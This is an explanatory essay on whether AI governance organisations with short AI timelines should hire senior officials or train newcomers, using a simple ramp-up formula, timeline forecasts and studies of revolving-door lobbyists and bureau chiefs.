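# Short AI timelines as an argument for hiring senior people over training new entrants in AI governance

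## What is the argument for hiring senior people when timelines are short?

AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how companies and governments build and use advanced artificial intelligence. The people who do it include researchers, lobbyists, civil servants and staff who write safety rules inside AI companies. One part of the field worries mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning AI disasters on the scale of mass death or a loss of human control over AI systems. An organisation in that part can fill a post by hiring someone with a long career in government, law, national security or politics, or by training someone whose career is just starting.

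Whether to hire senior people or train new entrants depends partly on timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will be able to do most valuable human work or automate AI research. Many writers call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI). Short timelines are forecasts of AGI within about five years. The shorter the timelines, the less time new entrants have to become useful, and the more attractive it looks to hire people who already are.

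Consider a small nonprofit in Washington with money for one expensive hire. It has found a candidate, a former deputy assistant secretary who spent eighteen years in the Commerce and Defense departments. She knows the congressional staff who draft technology bills, and her old colleagues return her calls. She also has a security clearance, the permission to see classified information that a government grants after a background check. She has never worked on AI risk. For the same money the nonprofit could take on, say, four people in their twenties who have read a great deal about AI risk and know nobody in Congress. (Four is a made-up number, and the real ratio matters a good deal.)

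A funder faces the same choice. Its grant can pay the official's salary, or it can go to field-building, which means increasing the number and quality of people working on a problem rather than working on it directly. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives conferences, university groups, career guidance and fellowships as examples. A fellowship is a fixed-term placement, often a few months long, that gives a newcomer training, a mentor and introductions. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the public evidence on hiring in the field, counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy, and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. So the hiring nonprofit would have no trouble finding applicants for the four junior posts.

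### The argument in five premises

Written out, the case for hiring the official runs as follows.

1. The window closes soon. The window is the period in which policy decisions can still change how the arrival of advanced AI goes, and "soon" means within about five years. What needs testing is how a closing window changes the value of a hire.
2. New entrants need years to gain influence over those decisions. A new entrant is a recruit at the start of a career, usually one who comes through a fellowship or a first job in the field. The test is how soon such people become useful, and how long their value lasts.
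3. Senior people already have influence. A senior hire has roughly ten or more years in government, law, national security or politics, and is usually new to AI risk. Whether the premise holds depends on what such a person brings to AI policy that a newcomer cannot.
4. An organisation can recruit senior people and brief them quickly. Two questions bear on this: how scarce and expensive they are, and whether long experience makes them slower to adapt to advanced AI.
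5. Senior people will use their influence for the purpose the organisation had in mind. Here the doubt is whether they keep catastrophic risk at the top of their priorities once they have the job.

Therefore an organisation with a fixed budget and short timelines should hire the senior person rather than train newcomers.

No single text seems to set out the whole argument. The numbered version is a reconstruction from forum posts, their comments and a few surveys, most of them from 2022 to 2026. Some people who supplied a premise did not draw the conclusion.

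Each premise supports a different part of the argument. A short window and slow newcomers count against the four trainees, but they are not yet a reason to hire the official, who might be just as late if she needs a year to leave her present job and another to learn how companies train and test AI models. If newcomers can do useful work within a year, the argument is no longer mainly about time, and the choice becomes an ordinary comparison of what one official and four juniors can each do for the money. And if the official cares more about some other aim of AI policy, such as keeping ahead of China, her speed is no advantage, because she will be working on something the nonprofit did not hire her to do.

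### Lag times: the origin of the argument

The premise that newcomers take a long time to contribute goes back at least to Chris Leong's *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (2022). Leong, who was himself recruiting people into AI safety, described what has to happen before outreach has its full effect. Somebody has to plan a programme, run it, improve it and scale it up, and several cohorts have to pass through it. The participants then have to advance far enough in their careers to do useful research, and then do that research.

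He put hypothetical numbers on this for a local AI safety group: two years to develop good programmes, two to scale them up, five years of running them, five for members to become capable researchers and five of effective research. The last cohort would finish after nineteen years. Useful work would begin sooner, since someone who joined when the group reached full size, in year four, would be capable by year nine, but that is still too late for a five-year window. Placing a student in a programme that already runs well avoids the start-up phase. Even then, the ramp-up time, the delay between the decision to recruit or train someone and their first useful independent work, is five years on Leong's figures, which is the whole window.

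Much therefore depends on the five-year ramp-up, for which Leong offered no evidence. The figure was part of an illustration about researchers rather than people who work on policy. A commenter on the post had the impression that many leading safety researchers had been strong almost from the start, or after about a year. With a one-year ramp-up, the same student would have four useful years before the window closes.

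Leong wanted would-be movement builders to start sooner and funders to pay for more of their projects. He did not conclude that organisations should hire senior people. He considered aiming outreach at established researchers, which would shorten the lag, and thought it possible but harder, because junior people have more time to engage and young people tend to be more open to new ideas. Both points count against the premise that senior people are quick to recruit and brief. He was also unsure about the timelines. In the comments, he put the chance of short ones between 25% and 70%, and added that most of humanity's chance of survival might lie in longer ones, where training has time to take effect.

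Thomas Woodside moved the argument towards senior people in a reply. He argued that if AGI was five years away, movement-building among undergraduates would not matter at all, and that the crunch time for it had already passed. In an edit, he clarified that he meant only undergraduates, and that the timing would be different for talking to technology executives, policymakers and established machine-learning researchers. This is about as close as the 2022 discussion came to the full argument. But Woodside was discussing persuading people who still held influential positions. Someone hired after leaving such a position may have lost some of her influence with it.

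### The other premises, piece by piece

*The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, states the idea of a closing window most clearly. AI systems have begun to do parts of AI research, such as writing the software that tests new models. If that continues, years of expected progress could fit into months, and rules that assume a predictable pace of innovation could be obsolete within months of taking effect. On this account, the window may close some time before AGI exists, because a law that arrives in time for one generation of systems may not fit the next.

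Policy windows also depend on things other than AI timelines. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li asked 54 AI safety experts whether the field should be sprinting, and 19 replied. About eight preferred a steadier pace because they expected the field's leverage to stay high for five to ten years. Those who wanted to sprint mentioned short timelines, but also a coming summit in Britain and the American election. One reason given for patience was that more policy windows were likely later on. An organisation that hires for one window may well still be working during the next, and by then its trainees would have had some years to develop.

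Forecasts also change. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a post from late 2024, assumed AGI by the end of 2027. In February 2026 its writer moved the date to the end of 2029 but stood by the recommendations. A nonprofit that turned away trainees in December 2024 because it expected AGI within three years would have had five years under the revised forecast. The date could just as easily move earlier, so this isn't an argument for training, but it does show how heavily the first premise depends on an accurate forecast.

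The same post contains the bluntest version of the claim about influence. It lists the players who will matter as AGI approaches, including company leaders, safety researchers and the United States government. It deliberately leaves out the AI safety community, arguing that outsiders without much financial, social or intellectual capital will have little leverage. The writer expected the government to take close control of the leading AI companies, and warned that officials would probably put people without the relevant expertise in charge unless they already knew the experts. The writer therefore suggested that readers ask whether an important decision-maker would think to call them first. The answer may be yes for the former deputy assistant secretary. But the post's advice is for individuals, who it says should skip intermediate career steps and apply directly to the places that matter.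 It does not advise anyone to hire her.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post, estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. This is a guess, but the post offers some support for it: of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, only one mentions "takeover". If the guess is anywhere near right, chances to be heard by policymakers are scarce, and someone who can get a meeting with a minister or a committee chair is worth a lot, though she would still need to know what to say.

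There is less evidence on quick recruitment, and most of it suggests that recruiting senior people is slow. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, policy, law and other professions, who described entering AI safety as their most complicated career move. They had to find their own way in, so an organisation that approached such people with a job offer might spare them much of the trouble. Government posts bring further delays. According to LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report on bringing outside experts into the American government during AI-related crises, long hiring times, clearance barriers and conflict-of-interest rules slow down existing routes. These delays strengthen the case for hiring the official, who has been through the clearance process before, over an equally senior person from industry who has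 not.

The closest thing to evidence on the last premise is anecdotal and concerns operations jobs, not policy ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes organisations that look for senior people to run finance, hiring and administration, and mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", where "aligned" means committed to the organisation's mission. The worry also applies to policy jobs and is, if anything, more serious there, because a lobbyist decides every day which of several aims to press, whereas a finance director who is indifferent to AI risk can still keep good accounts.

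### Who holds which view

People who have thought about the choice fall roughly into three groups. The first wants experienced political operators. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Only one of the 59 is reported as rating field-building for experienced people, who can lead organisations and bring their networks with them, as "much more important" than field-building for juniors. The same respondent complained that most existing fellowships work as internship programmes for the AI companies. A commenter objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular cluster of ideas. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites unpublished data that also show a high need for experienced political operators, as well as for people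 who combine technical and policy knowledge, but the review is less certain about governance than about any other part of the field.

The second group defends training newcomers even if timelines are very short. Its fullest recent statement is *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a staff member of the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). A reply to the objection about time, in the discussion beneath it, is that people often go from first contact to useful work in less than a year. Student organisers have taken a position in between. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, from March 2025, accepts that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline" and recommends graduate students and skilled researchers who could matter within two or three years. A commenter answered that undergraduates would often be the better bet over two years, because people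 with little experience in AI safety had produced some of its best work. The post also steers students who cannot contribute to technical research within three years towards governance, which it describes as quicker to learn because there was still so little AI regulation to study. This counts against the premise that newcomers are slow to become useful, although they can't gain influence over governance as quickly as they can learn about it.

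The third group wants both. The governance specialists in the survey by Justen and colleagues ranked current policymakers second among the groups they most wanted the field to reach, after information security experts, and put graduate policy students joint third. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, one team at Coefficient Giving plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the others hedge across different timelines. A foundation with several teams can split its work this way, but the nonprofit in Washington can afford only the official or the four trainees.

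## How does a closing window change the value of a hire?

Whether the Washington nonprofit hires a senior person or trains a new entrant, it will wait for a return, and if the window closes during the wait, the money will have achieved nothing. A shorter window therefore lowers the value of both choices, and it lowers the value of the slower one more. The size of the difference depends on a few quantities that fit into one short formula.

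### The comparison, step by step

Suppose an open window has the same chance of closing every month and stays open for T years on average. The chance that it is still open after t years is then e^(−t/T), where e is about 2.718. If T is 3, that chance is 72% after one year, 37% after three years and 14% after six.

An employer hires someone who produces nothing during a ramp-up of d years and then produces v a year, in whatever unit the employer uses for useful influence on policy. The employer budgets c a year for her from the first day until the window closes. If it expects the window to close in T years, it expects to spend c × T in all.

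She gets to produce something only if the window is still open after d years, and the chance of that is exp(−d/T). Because the risk of closing never changes, an open window always has another T years to run on average, however long it has lasted already. Her expected output is therefore v × T × exp(−d/T). Dividing this by the expected spending gives her output per dollar:

(v / c) × exp(−d / T)

Now write S for the senior hire and J for the junior one, the new entrant. The senior hire is the better buy when

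v_S / v_J > (c_S / c_J) × exp(−(d_J − d_S) / T)

The left side is the ratio of the senior person's output to the junior's. The right side is the minimum ratio that justifies hiring the senior person. If nobody needed ramp-up time, that minimum would be the cost ratio, since someone who costs three times as much should get three times as much done. The exponential term lowers the minimum when the junior takes longer to start.

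Suppose, using invented numbers, that a senior hire costs three times as much as a new entrant, who takes 1.5 years longer to become useful. To be worth the extra cost, the senior hire must be 2.6 times as productive as the new entrant if T = 10, 1.8 times if T = 3, and 1.1 times if T = 1.5. These figures would be a third higher at the four-to-one cost ratio in the Washington example. The table gives the required productivity ratio for other gaps in ramp-up time.

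| Difference in ramp-up time | T = 10 years | T = 3 years | T = 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior 4.5 years slower | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Junior 1.5 years slower | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Junior 3 months slower | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Both equally fast | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Senior 6 months slower | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The formula depends on the timeline only through the ratio of the ramp-up gap to T, so halving the gap has the same effect as doubling the time left. An employer who cuts T from 3 to 1.5 after reading an alarming forecast lowers the bar from 1.8 to 1.1. If the employer instead learns that trainees need only three months longer than officials to ramp up, the bar at T = 3 rises from 1.8 to 2.8, a larger change in the opposite direction. People debating this choice focus mostly on T, but the gap deserves at least as much attention.

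When both hires take equally long, T does not affect the choice, so a person who expects AGI next year should choose the same way as one who expects it in 2060. The top row uses Leong's illustrative five years for a newcomer, against six months for an official. With those figures and T = 3, the official is the better hire even if she gets less done than one trainee. The bottom row covers an official who is delayed by a notice period, a clearance or a conflict-of-interest rule for longer than it takes to train a newcomer. In that case, shorter timelines are a reason against hiring her.

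The formula counts the official's salary from the first day, but a nonprofit doesn't pay her while she works out her notice. If it can put that money to good use in the meantime, the formula overstates the loss from waiting for her. The assumption is about right for a trainee, who receives a stipend during the training.

The other assumption is that the closing date is random. If everyone knew instead that the window would close in exactly three years, an official who needed six months to become useful would have 2.5 useful years, and a trainee who needed two years would have one. The bar would then be 3 × 1/2.5, or 1.2, well below the 1.8 of the random version. A fixed deadline is worse for people who take longer to become useful because it rules out the chance that the window stays open much longer than expected.

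### What the formula leaves out

Trainees improve with practice, while a former official's contacts retire, change jobs or lose elections, and her knowledge of government gradually goes out of date. Both effects raise the bar, especially when the window is long. Suppose, again with invented rates, that trainees' output grows by 10% a year once they are useful and the official's falls by 10% a year. With juniors 1.5 years slower and a cost ratio of 3, the bar goes from 1.1 to 1.5 at T = 1.5, from 1.8 to 3.4 at T = 3 and from 2.2 to 6.7 at T = 5. The timeline therefore matters more than in the plain formula. The calculation fails for much longer windows, because nobody's output grows by 10% a year for ever.

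The formula also implies spending the entire budget on whichever kind of hire it ranks higher. In practice, each further hire of the same kind adds less. A second former official who knows the same committee staff brings fewer new contacts than the first, and a fifth trainee competes with the other four for a supervisor's attention. An organisation with money for several posts may well do best with some of each, even if one kind of hire looks better for the first post.

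To put a single figure on output, v, an employer also has to decide how many careful memos on testing requirements a meeting with a committee chair is worth. Two employers with identical timelines could reasonably disagree about that by a factor of two or three.

The last omission is that policy decisions do not arrive at a steady rate. Before turning to that, it helps to know what values of T people believe.

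### How long might the window stay open?

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo and best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI passes human ability within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027. This means, roughly, AI so capable that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

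Lifland and colleagues' biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

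This forecast is uncertain. It was published in a hurry with a warning about possible modelling errors, though it describes them as unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Different extrapolation methods gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The forecast for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but a governance organisation might hire people to help bring one about. If they succeed, the window stays open longer than the forecast implies.

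The group's dates have also moved a great deal within a year. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a column in the Japanese trade press, reports that the group's December 2025 model forecast automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, partly because the new model allowed for power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April, Kokotajlo's own median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the project's next update, in August, Brendan Halstead, another member, gave 60% to automated coding by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He had lowered these from the model's 70% and nearly 90%, which felt too confident to him. Three months later he was among those who expected a harder milestone in 2027.

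Other people who have thought about this for years expect more time. Ajeya Cotra, who in 2024 led grantmaking on technical AI safety at what is now Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that AI better than the best human experts at any task done remotely on a computer would probably come in the early 2030s. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave 2038 as his central date for the deadline for alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend), though he could not rule out a deadline only nine months away.

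These forecasts are about different milestones, and the word "AGI" makes them even harder to compare. Cotra described a panel where seven of ten people expected AGI by 2030, defined as AI that can do everything humans can do. Eight of the same ten thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she pressed some of them, they fell back on a much weaker definition of AGI. Someone who hires for a five-year window because "most experts expect AGI by 2030" may be relying on people who don't expect anything very dramatic to happen.

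Cotra also reported a very strong correlation between how much people expect AI to speed up science and how much they worry about AI. Organisations that work on catastrophic risk get their forecasts mainly from worried people. This is a reason to give some weight to the economists who, by her account, expect the world of 2050 to differ from today's by a manageable amount, though the worried people's forecasts may still be right.

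The forecasts can supply T in the formula. If the window has an even chance of having closed by the forecaster's central date, T is the number of years until that date divided by 0.69. The next table counts from the end of 2026, uses the middle of the year where the forecaster gave only a year, uses 2032 for Cotra's "early 2030s", and keeps the cost ratio of 3 and the gap of 1.5 years.

| Forecast | Even-odds date | T in years | Bar for the senior hire |
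|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, all white-collar work | end of 2027 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Kokotajlo in mid-2026 | 2029 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Cotra | 2032 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit | 2033 | 9.4 | 2.6 |
| Ord | 2038 | 16.6 | 2.7 |

The second row is the median that Rodriguez reported for Kokotajlo a few months before the November update, along with a 10–20% chance of a long plateau. The bar for a senior hire is nearly the same in the last three rows, at about two and a half times a junior's productivity, even though Cotra's and Ord's forecasts are six years apart. Only the first two forecasts change the bar much, and the first changes it most.

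In the discussion under the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters argued that a one-year difference between their forecasts matters more in practice when the date is near than when it is a decade off. In the formula, going from T = 1.5 to T = 2.5 raises the bar from 1.1 to about 1.6, while going from 10 to 11 raises it by less than 0.05. So an organisation that already believes in very short timelines has the most to gain from getting the date right, but it is relying on the kind of forecast that has just moved by a year or more in three months.

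### Todd's three scenarios

Few planners believe in a single date for AGI. In two interviews in May 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggested planning across three scenarios. In the shortest, AI companies automate their own research within a few years, which speeds up further research, and AGI arrives around 2028 to 2030. In the middle one, this happens in the early 2030s because growth in computing power slows once chip factories have no spare capacity. AI progress may then depend on building many more chips, which Todd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* might take 3 to 10 years rather than six months. In the third, current methods stop producing improvements and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

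Some people argue that everyone should act as if the shortest scenario were true. They say it is the most dangerous because the world would be least prepared, and that anyone who turns out to be wrong can make new plans later. Todd gives this view some weight, and the formula helps show how much depends on it.

Suppose an employer gives even odds to T = 1.5 and T = 10, and that an official needs six months to become useful and a trainee two years. The bar is then 2.4, much closer to the 2.6 for T = 10 than to the 1.1 for T = 1.5, because most of the years in which anybody can do useful work lie in the long scenario. It drops to 1.9 only if each year in the short scenario is worth nearly seven times as much, so that the two scenarios carry the same total stakes. A substantial chance of very short timelines is therefore a weak reason to prefer senior hires unless work in the short scenario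 is also far more valuable per year, which may be true but needs its own defence.

Todd objects to planning only for the short scenario because it suits some people much better than others. A student who has just started college might not have graduated by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to help "maybe like 10 times, 100 times more", he told 80,000 Hours. The student's ability to help grows over the years, but the leverage of working on AI falls as the field fills up and decisions get made. Todd places the best year for a person's impact where the two curves cross. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him, wrote in summary that a graduate and a senior official have "wildly different leverage" and should time their impact accordingly.

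Impact is the product of ability and leverage, so it peaks when ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage falls. Crossing curves are a helpful shorthand for this, but ability and leverage come in different units, so where the curves cross depends on how the graph is scaled.

With T = 3, the chance that the window is still open falls by 28% a year. A tenfold climb over ten years is growth of 26% a year, and 1.26 × 0.72 is about 0.9, so a graduate's expected impact falls by about 10% with each year of waiting. A hundredfold climb is growth of 58% a year, and 1.58 × 0.72 is about 1.14, so expected impact rises by about 14% with each year of waiting. Todd's two multiples, which he offered as a rough guess, therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether waiting raises expected impact. Even with a hundredfold climb, the graduate would probably not reach the tenth year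 before the window closes, because it has only about a 4% chance of lasting that long.

An official who improves by perhaps 5% a year does best to act now at both T = 3 and T = 10. Todd similarly argues that established people find it harder to add to their "career capital" (skills, connections and credentials), so they can concentrate on the short scenarios, while younger people should generally aim at the medium ones.

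This advice is for people choosing careers, so an employer has to adapt it. It supports hiring a senior person for work that has to produce results by 2029. It also suggests that the trainees the nonprofit turns away could still contribute to the field later, since several years in a congressional office or a ministry might be the best preparation for the medium scenario, and another employer would pay for that training.

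Todd also thinks newcomers get started faster than the argument for senior hiring assumes. He told 80,000 Hours that people without an AI background can get into policy and government roles in a couple of months, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that it often takes a year. If trainees became useful, and not just employed, no more than three months later than an official would, the nonprofit would be in the row of the first table where timelines barely matter.

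He also argues that people should plan for the period when they can have most impact, which need not end when AGI arrives. This applies to both kinds of hire. He recommends planning over five to ten years, and argues that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost output in four or five. Under the formula's assumptions, with T = 5 and no output during the training year, the gain would have to be 22%, so a 20% gain would almost make up for the lost year. A month spent briefing the official on AI needs a gain of less than 2% to make up for the lost time.

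### One window or several?

The window discussed so far closes once, but elections and new terms repeatedly close one set of opportunities and open another. The US Congress that sits from January 2027 ends in January 2029, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The president elected in November 2028 takes office the following January. Voters elect a new European Parliament in 2029.

In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo discussed a decision an American president might face in 2028 or 2029 about whether to make a deal with China to slow AI development. He now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match its rules. The first step would need people who can draft limits on how companies use their computing power, and the second would need people who can negotiate with a foreign government.

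When decisions come in waves, a difference in ramp-up time matters only if a wave arrives during the gap. Suppose that the nonprofit hires at the end of 2026, and that the official is useful from mid-2027 and the trainees from the end of 2028. If the big decision belongs to the president who takes office in January 2029, both will be ready for it, and the official's head start is worth only what she does in the preceding eighteen months. If a third of everything that matters gets settled in those eighteen months and the rest later, she has to be twice as productive as a trainee to justify three times the cost. If half gets settled in that time, she has to be 1.5 times as productive, and if a tenth, 2.7 times.

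If the November forecast is right and AI research is fully automated before the end of 2027, many of the most important choices may come before the official has done anything useful, let alone the trainees. A nonprofit that believes this should perhaps hire neither and spend the money on people already in the right jobs, for example by funding extra staff for an expert who advises the relevant committee.

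Some decisions will remain open after very capable AI exists. Ord argues that a superintelligent system, like a brilliant graduate, might still lack the experience to do many jobs, and could take from six months to 20 years to reach senior competence, depending on the job. Todd thinks a slower transition could leave useful things to do for 10 or 15 years afterwards. Wiblin reports Ord's advice that governments hedge against early AI while building institutions and treaties that may take many years. If a treaty takes eight years to negotiate, some of the people who finish it in 2034 are probably in their first jobs now.

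## What does a senior person bring to AI policy that a newcomer cannot?

With the invented costs and delays used so far, the formula implies that the former deputy assistant secretary must be at least 1.1 to 2.7 times as productive as a newcomer, depending on the forecast, to justify hiring her. The formula can't establish whether real senior people are that productive. That depends on what they have that a 24-year-old lacks, and how much of it is still useful outside the offices where they acquired it.

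A senior person's most obvious asset is personal access to decision-makers. A committee aide who used to work with her will read her comments on a draft bill while the text can still change. She also knows procedure, such as which offices have to approve a rule before the Commerce Department can publish it, so she can take an argument to the person able to act on it. Officials who have never met her may take a warning more seriously because she once held a rank like theirs. She is eligible for senior posts, so a president could put her in charge of an office, where she would make decisions herself. If she has a security clearance, she can also join discussions that rest on classified evidence.

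A nonprofit that hires a senior person benefits from her access, knowledge and authority while she works there. Her clearance and her eligibility for senior posts mostly matter if she goes back into government, when the nonprofit no longer employs her. There is much more evidence on access than on any of these other assets.

### Access to decision-makers

People with good contacts tend to have other advantages, which makes it hard to tell what the contacts are worth. Congressional staffers who later become lobbyists seem to be good at their jobs before they leave. According to *Exit Strategy*, a study of congressional staffers, members of Congress who employ these future lobbyists have higher legislative productivity, especially in the staffers' final terms. Clients who pay these lobbyists well may be paying for their skill.

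*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of a lobbyist's connections from the value of their knowledge and ability. American law requires lobbying firms to report what each client pays them and which lobbyists did the work. The paper matches these reports, from 1998 to 2008, with the employment records of congressional staff. It then compares the revenue that senators' former staff brought in as lobbyists before and after their old boss left office. The departure doesn't change a lobbyist's ability or knowledge of procedure, but it means their old boss no longer has a vote in the Senate.

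Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left Congress, compared with other former staffers whose old bosses stayed. The median loss was about $182,000 a year, but this counts the full value of every contract a lobbyist worked on, so only part of it would have reached the lobbyist. The researchers also allowed revenue to change differently over time for each party and chamber, so a bad election for the Republicans, for example, should not produce the result by itself.

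The timing supports the view that lobbyists lost revenue because their senator left. Their revenue was not already falling beforehand, as it might have been if weak lobbyists tended to work for weak senators. It dropped in the first half-year after the departure and was still about 20% down three years later. The drop was also larger for more powerful politicians. Lobbyists lost 36% of their revenue when their senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for Appropriations, while those whose politicians sat on neither of the main money committees had no detectable loss. Across the House of Representatives, the loss was 8%, too small to distinguish from zero. The sample is fairly small, with only 88 lobbyists losing a senator and 145 losing a representative.

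For the nonprofit, the study's main weakness is that it measures what clients pay, and they may pay for a meeting that changes nothing. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of what clients got in return. They argue only that firms would be unlikely to hire connected people so eagerly if they expected nothing from it. The study also covers only one of each lobbyist's relationships, usually out of many, so it probably underestimates the value of a whole network. And it covers former congressional staff, whereas the official spent her career in two departments. The researchers suggest that people from agencies may rely less on contacts and more on expertise.

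Their averages allow a crude test of whether the official clears the formula's bar, which was 1.8 at T = 3. When each contract is split evenly among the people who worked on it, former congressional staff brought in about $350,000 a year each, lobbyists whose government experience was outside Congress $254,000, and those with no federal experience $170,000. The first two groups therefore brought in 2.1 and 1.5 times as much as the third. If revenue tracked usefulness, a former congressional aide would clear the bar and the official would not. Lobbyists without government experience are not beginners, so the ratio to a real newcomer is probably higher, and some of the gap must come from skill. Still, both ratios are well below the multiples of ten or a hundred that Todd gave for someone who has risen through government.

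### Whom you know against what you know

If only contacts mattered, a nonprofit could hire the best-connected person regardless of what she knew. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) tried to measure the importance of both contacts and expertise, using records on about 37,000 American lobbyists. They treated lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to the politician's campaigns, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues.

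Lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they were connected to. When a member of Congress moved from, say, a health committee to a defence committee, the lobbyists connected to that member became more likely to start working on defence. Depending on the method, their overlap with the politician's new issues was between 17% and 77% higher than for unconnected lobbyists. If they were selling knowledge of health policy, we would not expect them to change subject so readily. But the researchers found no such pattern when the lobbyist and the politician belonged to different parties.

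Among the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician, about 17% belonged to the opposite party. Among specialists the share was about 9 percentage points higher. Politicians seem more willing to listen to the other side when the person knows the subject. This makes sense if they want information, because an expert with the opposite bias is a useful check on friendly ones. If one of the four trainees becomes an expert on, say, how companies test models for dangerous abilities, that person may get a hearing from both parties, while the official's old colleagues may all be on one side. But this kind of access is uncommon, since opposite-party specialists made up only 7.6% of the lobbyists connected to the average politician.

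Lobbying clients paid more for contacts than for expertise. A lobbying report that included someone with a relevant connection brought in 8–10% more money than a similar report without one, while a relevant specialist added 3–5%. Most of Bertrand and colleagues' estimates of the value of individual lobbyists still showed a premium for contacts, but specialists had none. Specialists also did not earn more when their issue became a hot topic in Congress. Instead, non-specialists started lobbying on it.

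Pay reflects scarcity as well as usefulness, so a specialist may contribute as much to a good law as a well-connected person and earn less because specialists are easier to find. That scarcity still matters for hiring. If knowledge of an issue is easy to find and contacts are not, briefing a well-connected person on AI is more promising than waiting for a well-briefed person to build connections. This argument is weaker if learning enough about advanced AI takes longer than learning enough about a farm subsidy.

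Contacts with congressional staff can also be valuable. Joshua McCrain, a political scientist, counted the people with whom each former staffer had ever shared a congressional office and who still worked in Congress during the staffer's first year as a lobbyist. In *Cashing In On Connections*, McCrain estimates that a lobbyist with 128 such ties brings in $155,000 more revenue in a year than one with 70, or about $2,700 per former colleague. For lobbyists with certain backgrounds the figure was $360,000. The published version, *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), attributes most of these lobbyists' higher value to such ties. This evidence is weaker than that from the senators' departures. McCrain adjusted for job title and for the chamber in which people had worked, but those with more surviving ties may also be more sociable or more able.

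An organization can also gain contacts when its staff leave for government. Egerod and McCrain found that lobbying firms' revenue rose by 36%, or roughly $320,000 a year, after one of their lobbyists took a government job. A nonprofit whose trainee takes a job with a congressional committee may gain something similar on a smaller scale, though a junior aide is presumably a less valuable contact than an experienced lobbyist who moves into government. Egerod and McCrain also found that ties to congressional offices are worth more than ties to executive agencies, which again somewhat weakens the case for hiring an official from Commerce and Defense.

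### Knowledge of procedure and performance in office

Lobbyists often say that people hire them for what they know. Several older surveys cited by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that knowledge of policy and process mattered more than personal connections, but lobbyists have an obvious reason to prefer that answer. People who run parts of government offer better evidence of how valuable knowledge of government is.

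Under George W. Bush, the White House budget office graded federal programmes from 0 to 100, using 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about their design, planning, management and results. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) used these grades to compare bureau chiefs who were political appointees, chosen by the president, with those who were career managers from the permanent civil service. Programmes under appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower, after Lewis adjusted for the type of programme, its budget and the politics of its creation. This is a moderate difference, about the distance between the 90th and 95th percentiles.

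Both groups consist of senior people, so the study cannot show what a senior person adds over a junior one, but it gives some evidence on which kinds of experience help. Chiefs who had worked in the same bureau before taking charge of it scored 4 to 5 points higher. Each additional ten months in the post added another 2 to 2.5 points, though the gains ran out after seven to ten years. Advanced degrees and private-sector management experience made no detectable difference. More surprisingly, earlier public management experience and jobs in other federal departments made none either.

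Knowledge of procedure seems to be specific to an institution. The official's eighteen years in Commerce and Defense should help her there, but she may be nearly as lost as a newcomer in a Senate committee or the Treasury. If a nonprofit wants to influence a particular decision, it should look for someone from the office that will make it, even someone less senior. The results on tenure also cast doubt on the six-month ramp-up assumed for the official in the earlier examples. Six months may be enough for her to start talking to old colleagues about AI, but it looks short for someone taking over an unfamiliar agency, since Lewis found chiefs still improving after years in the job.

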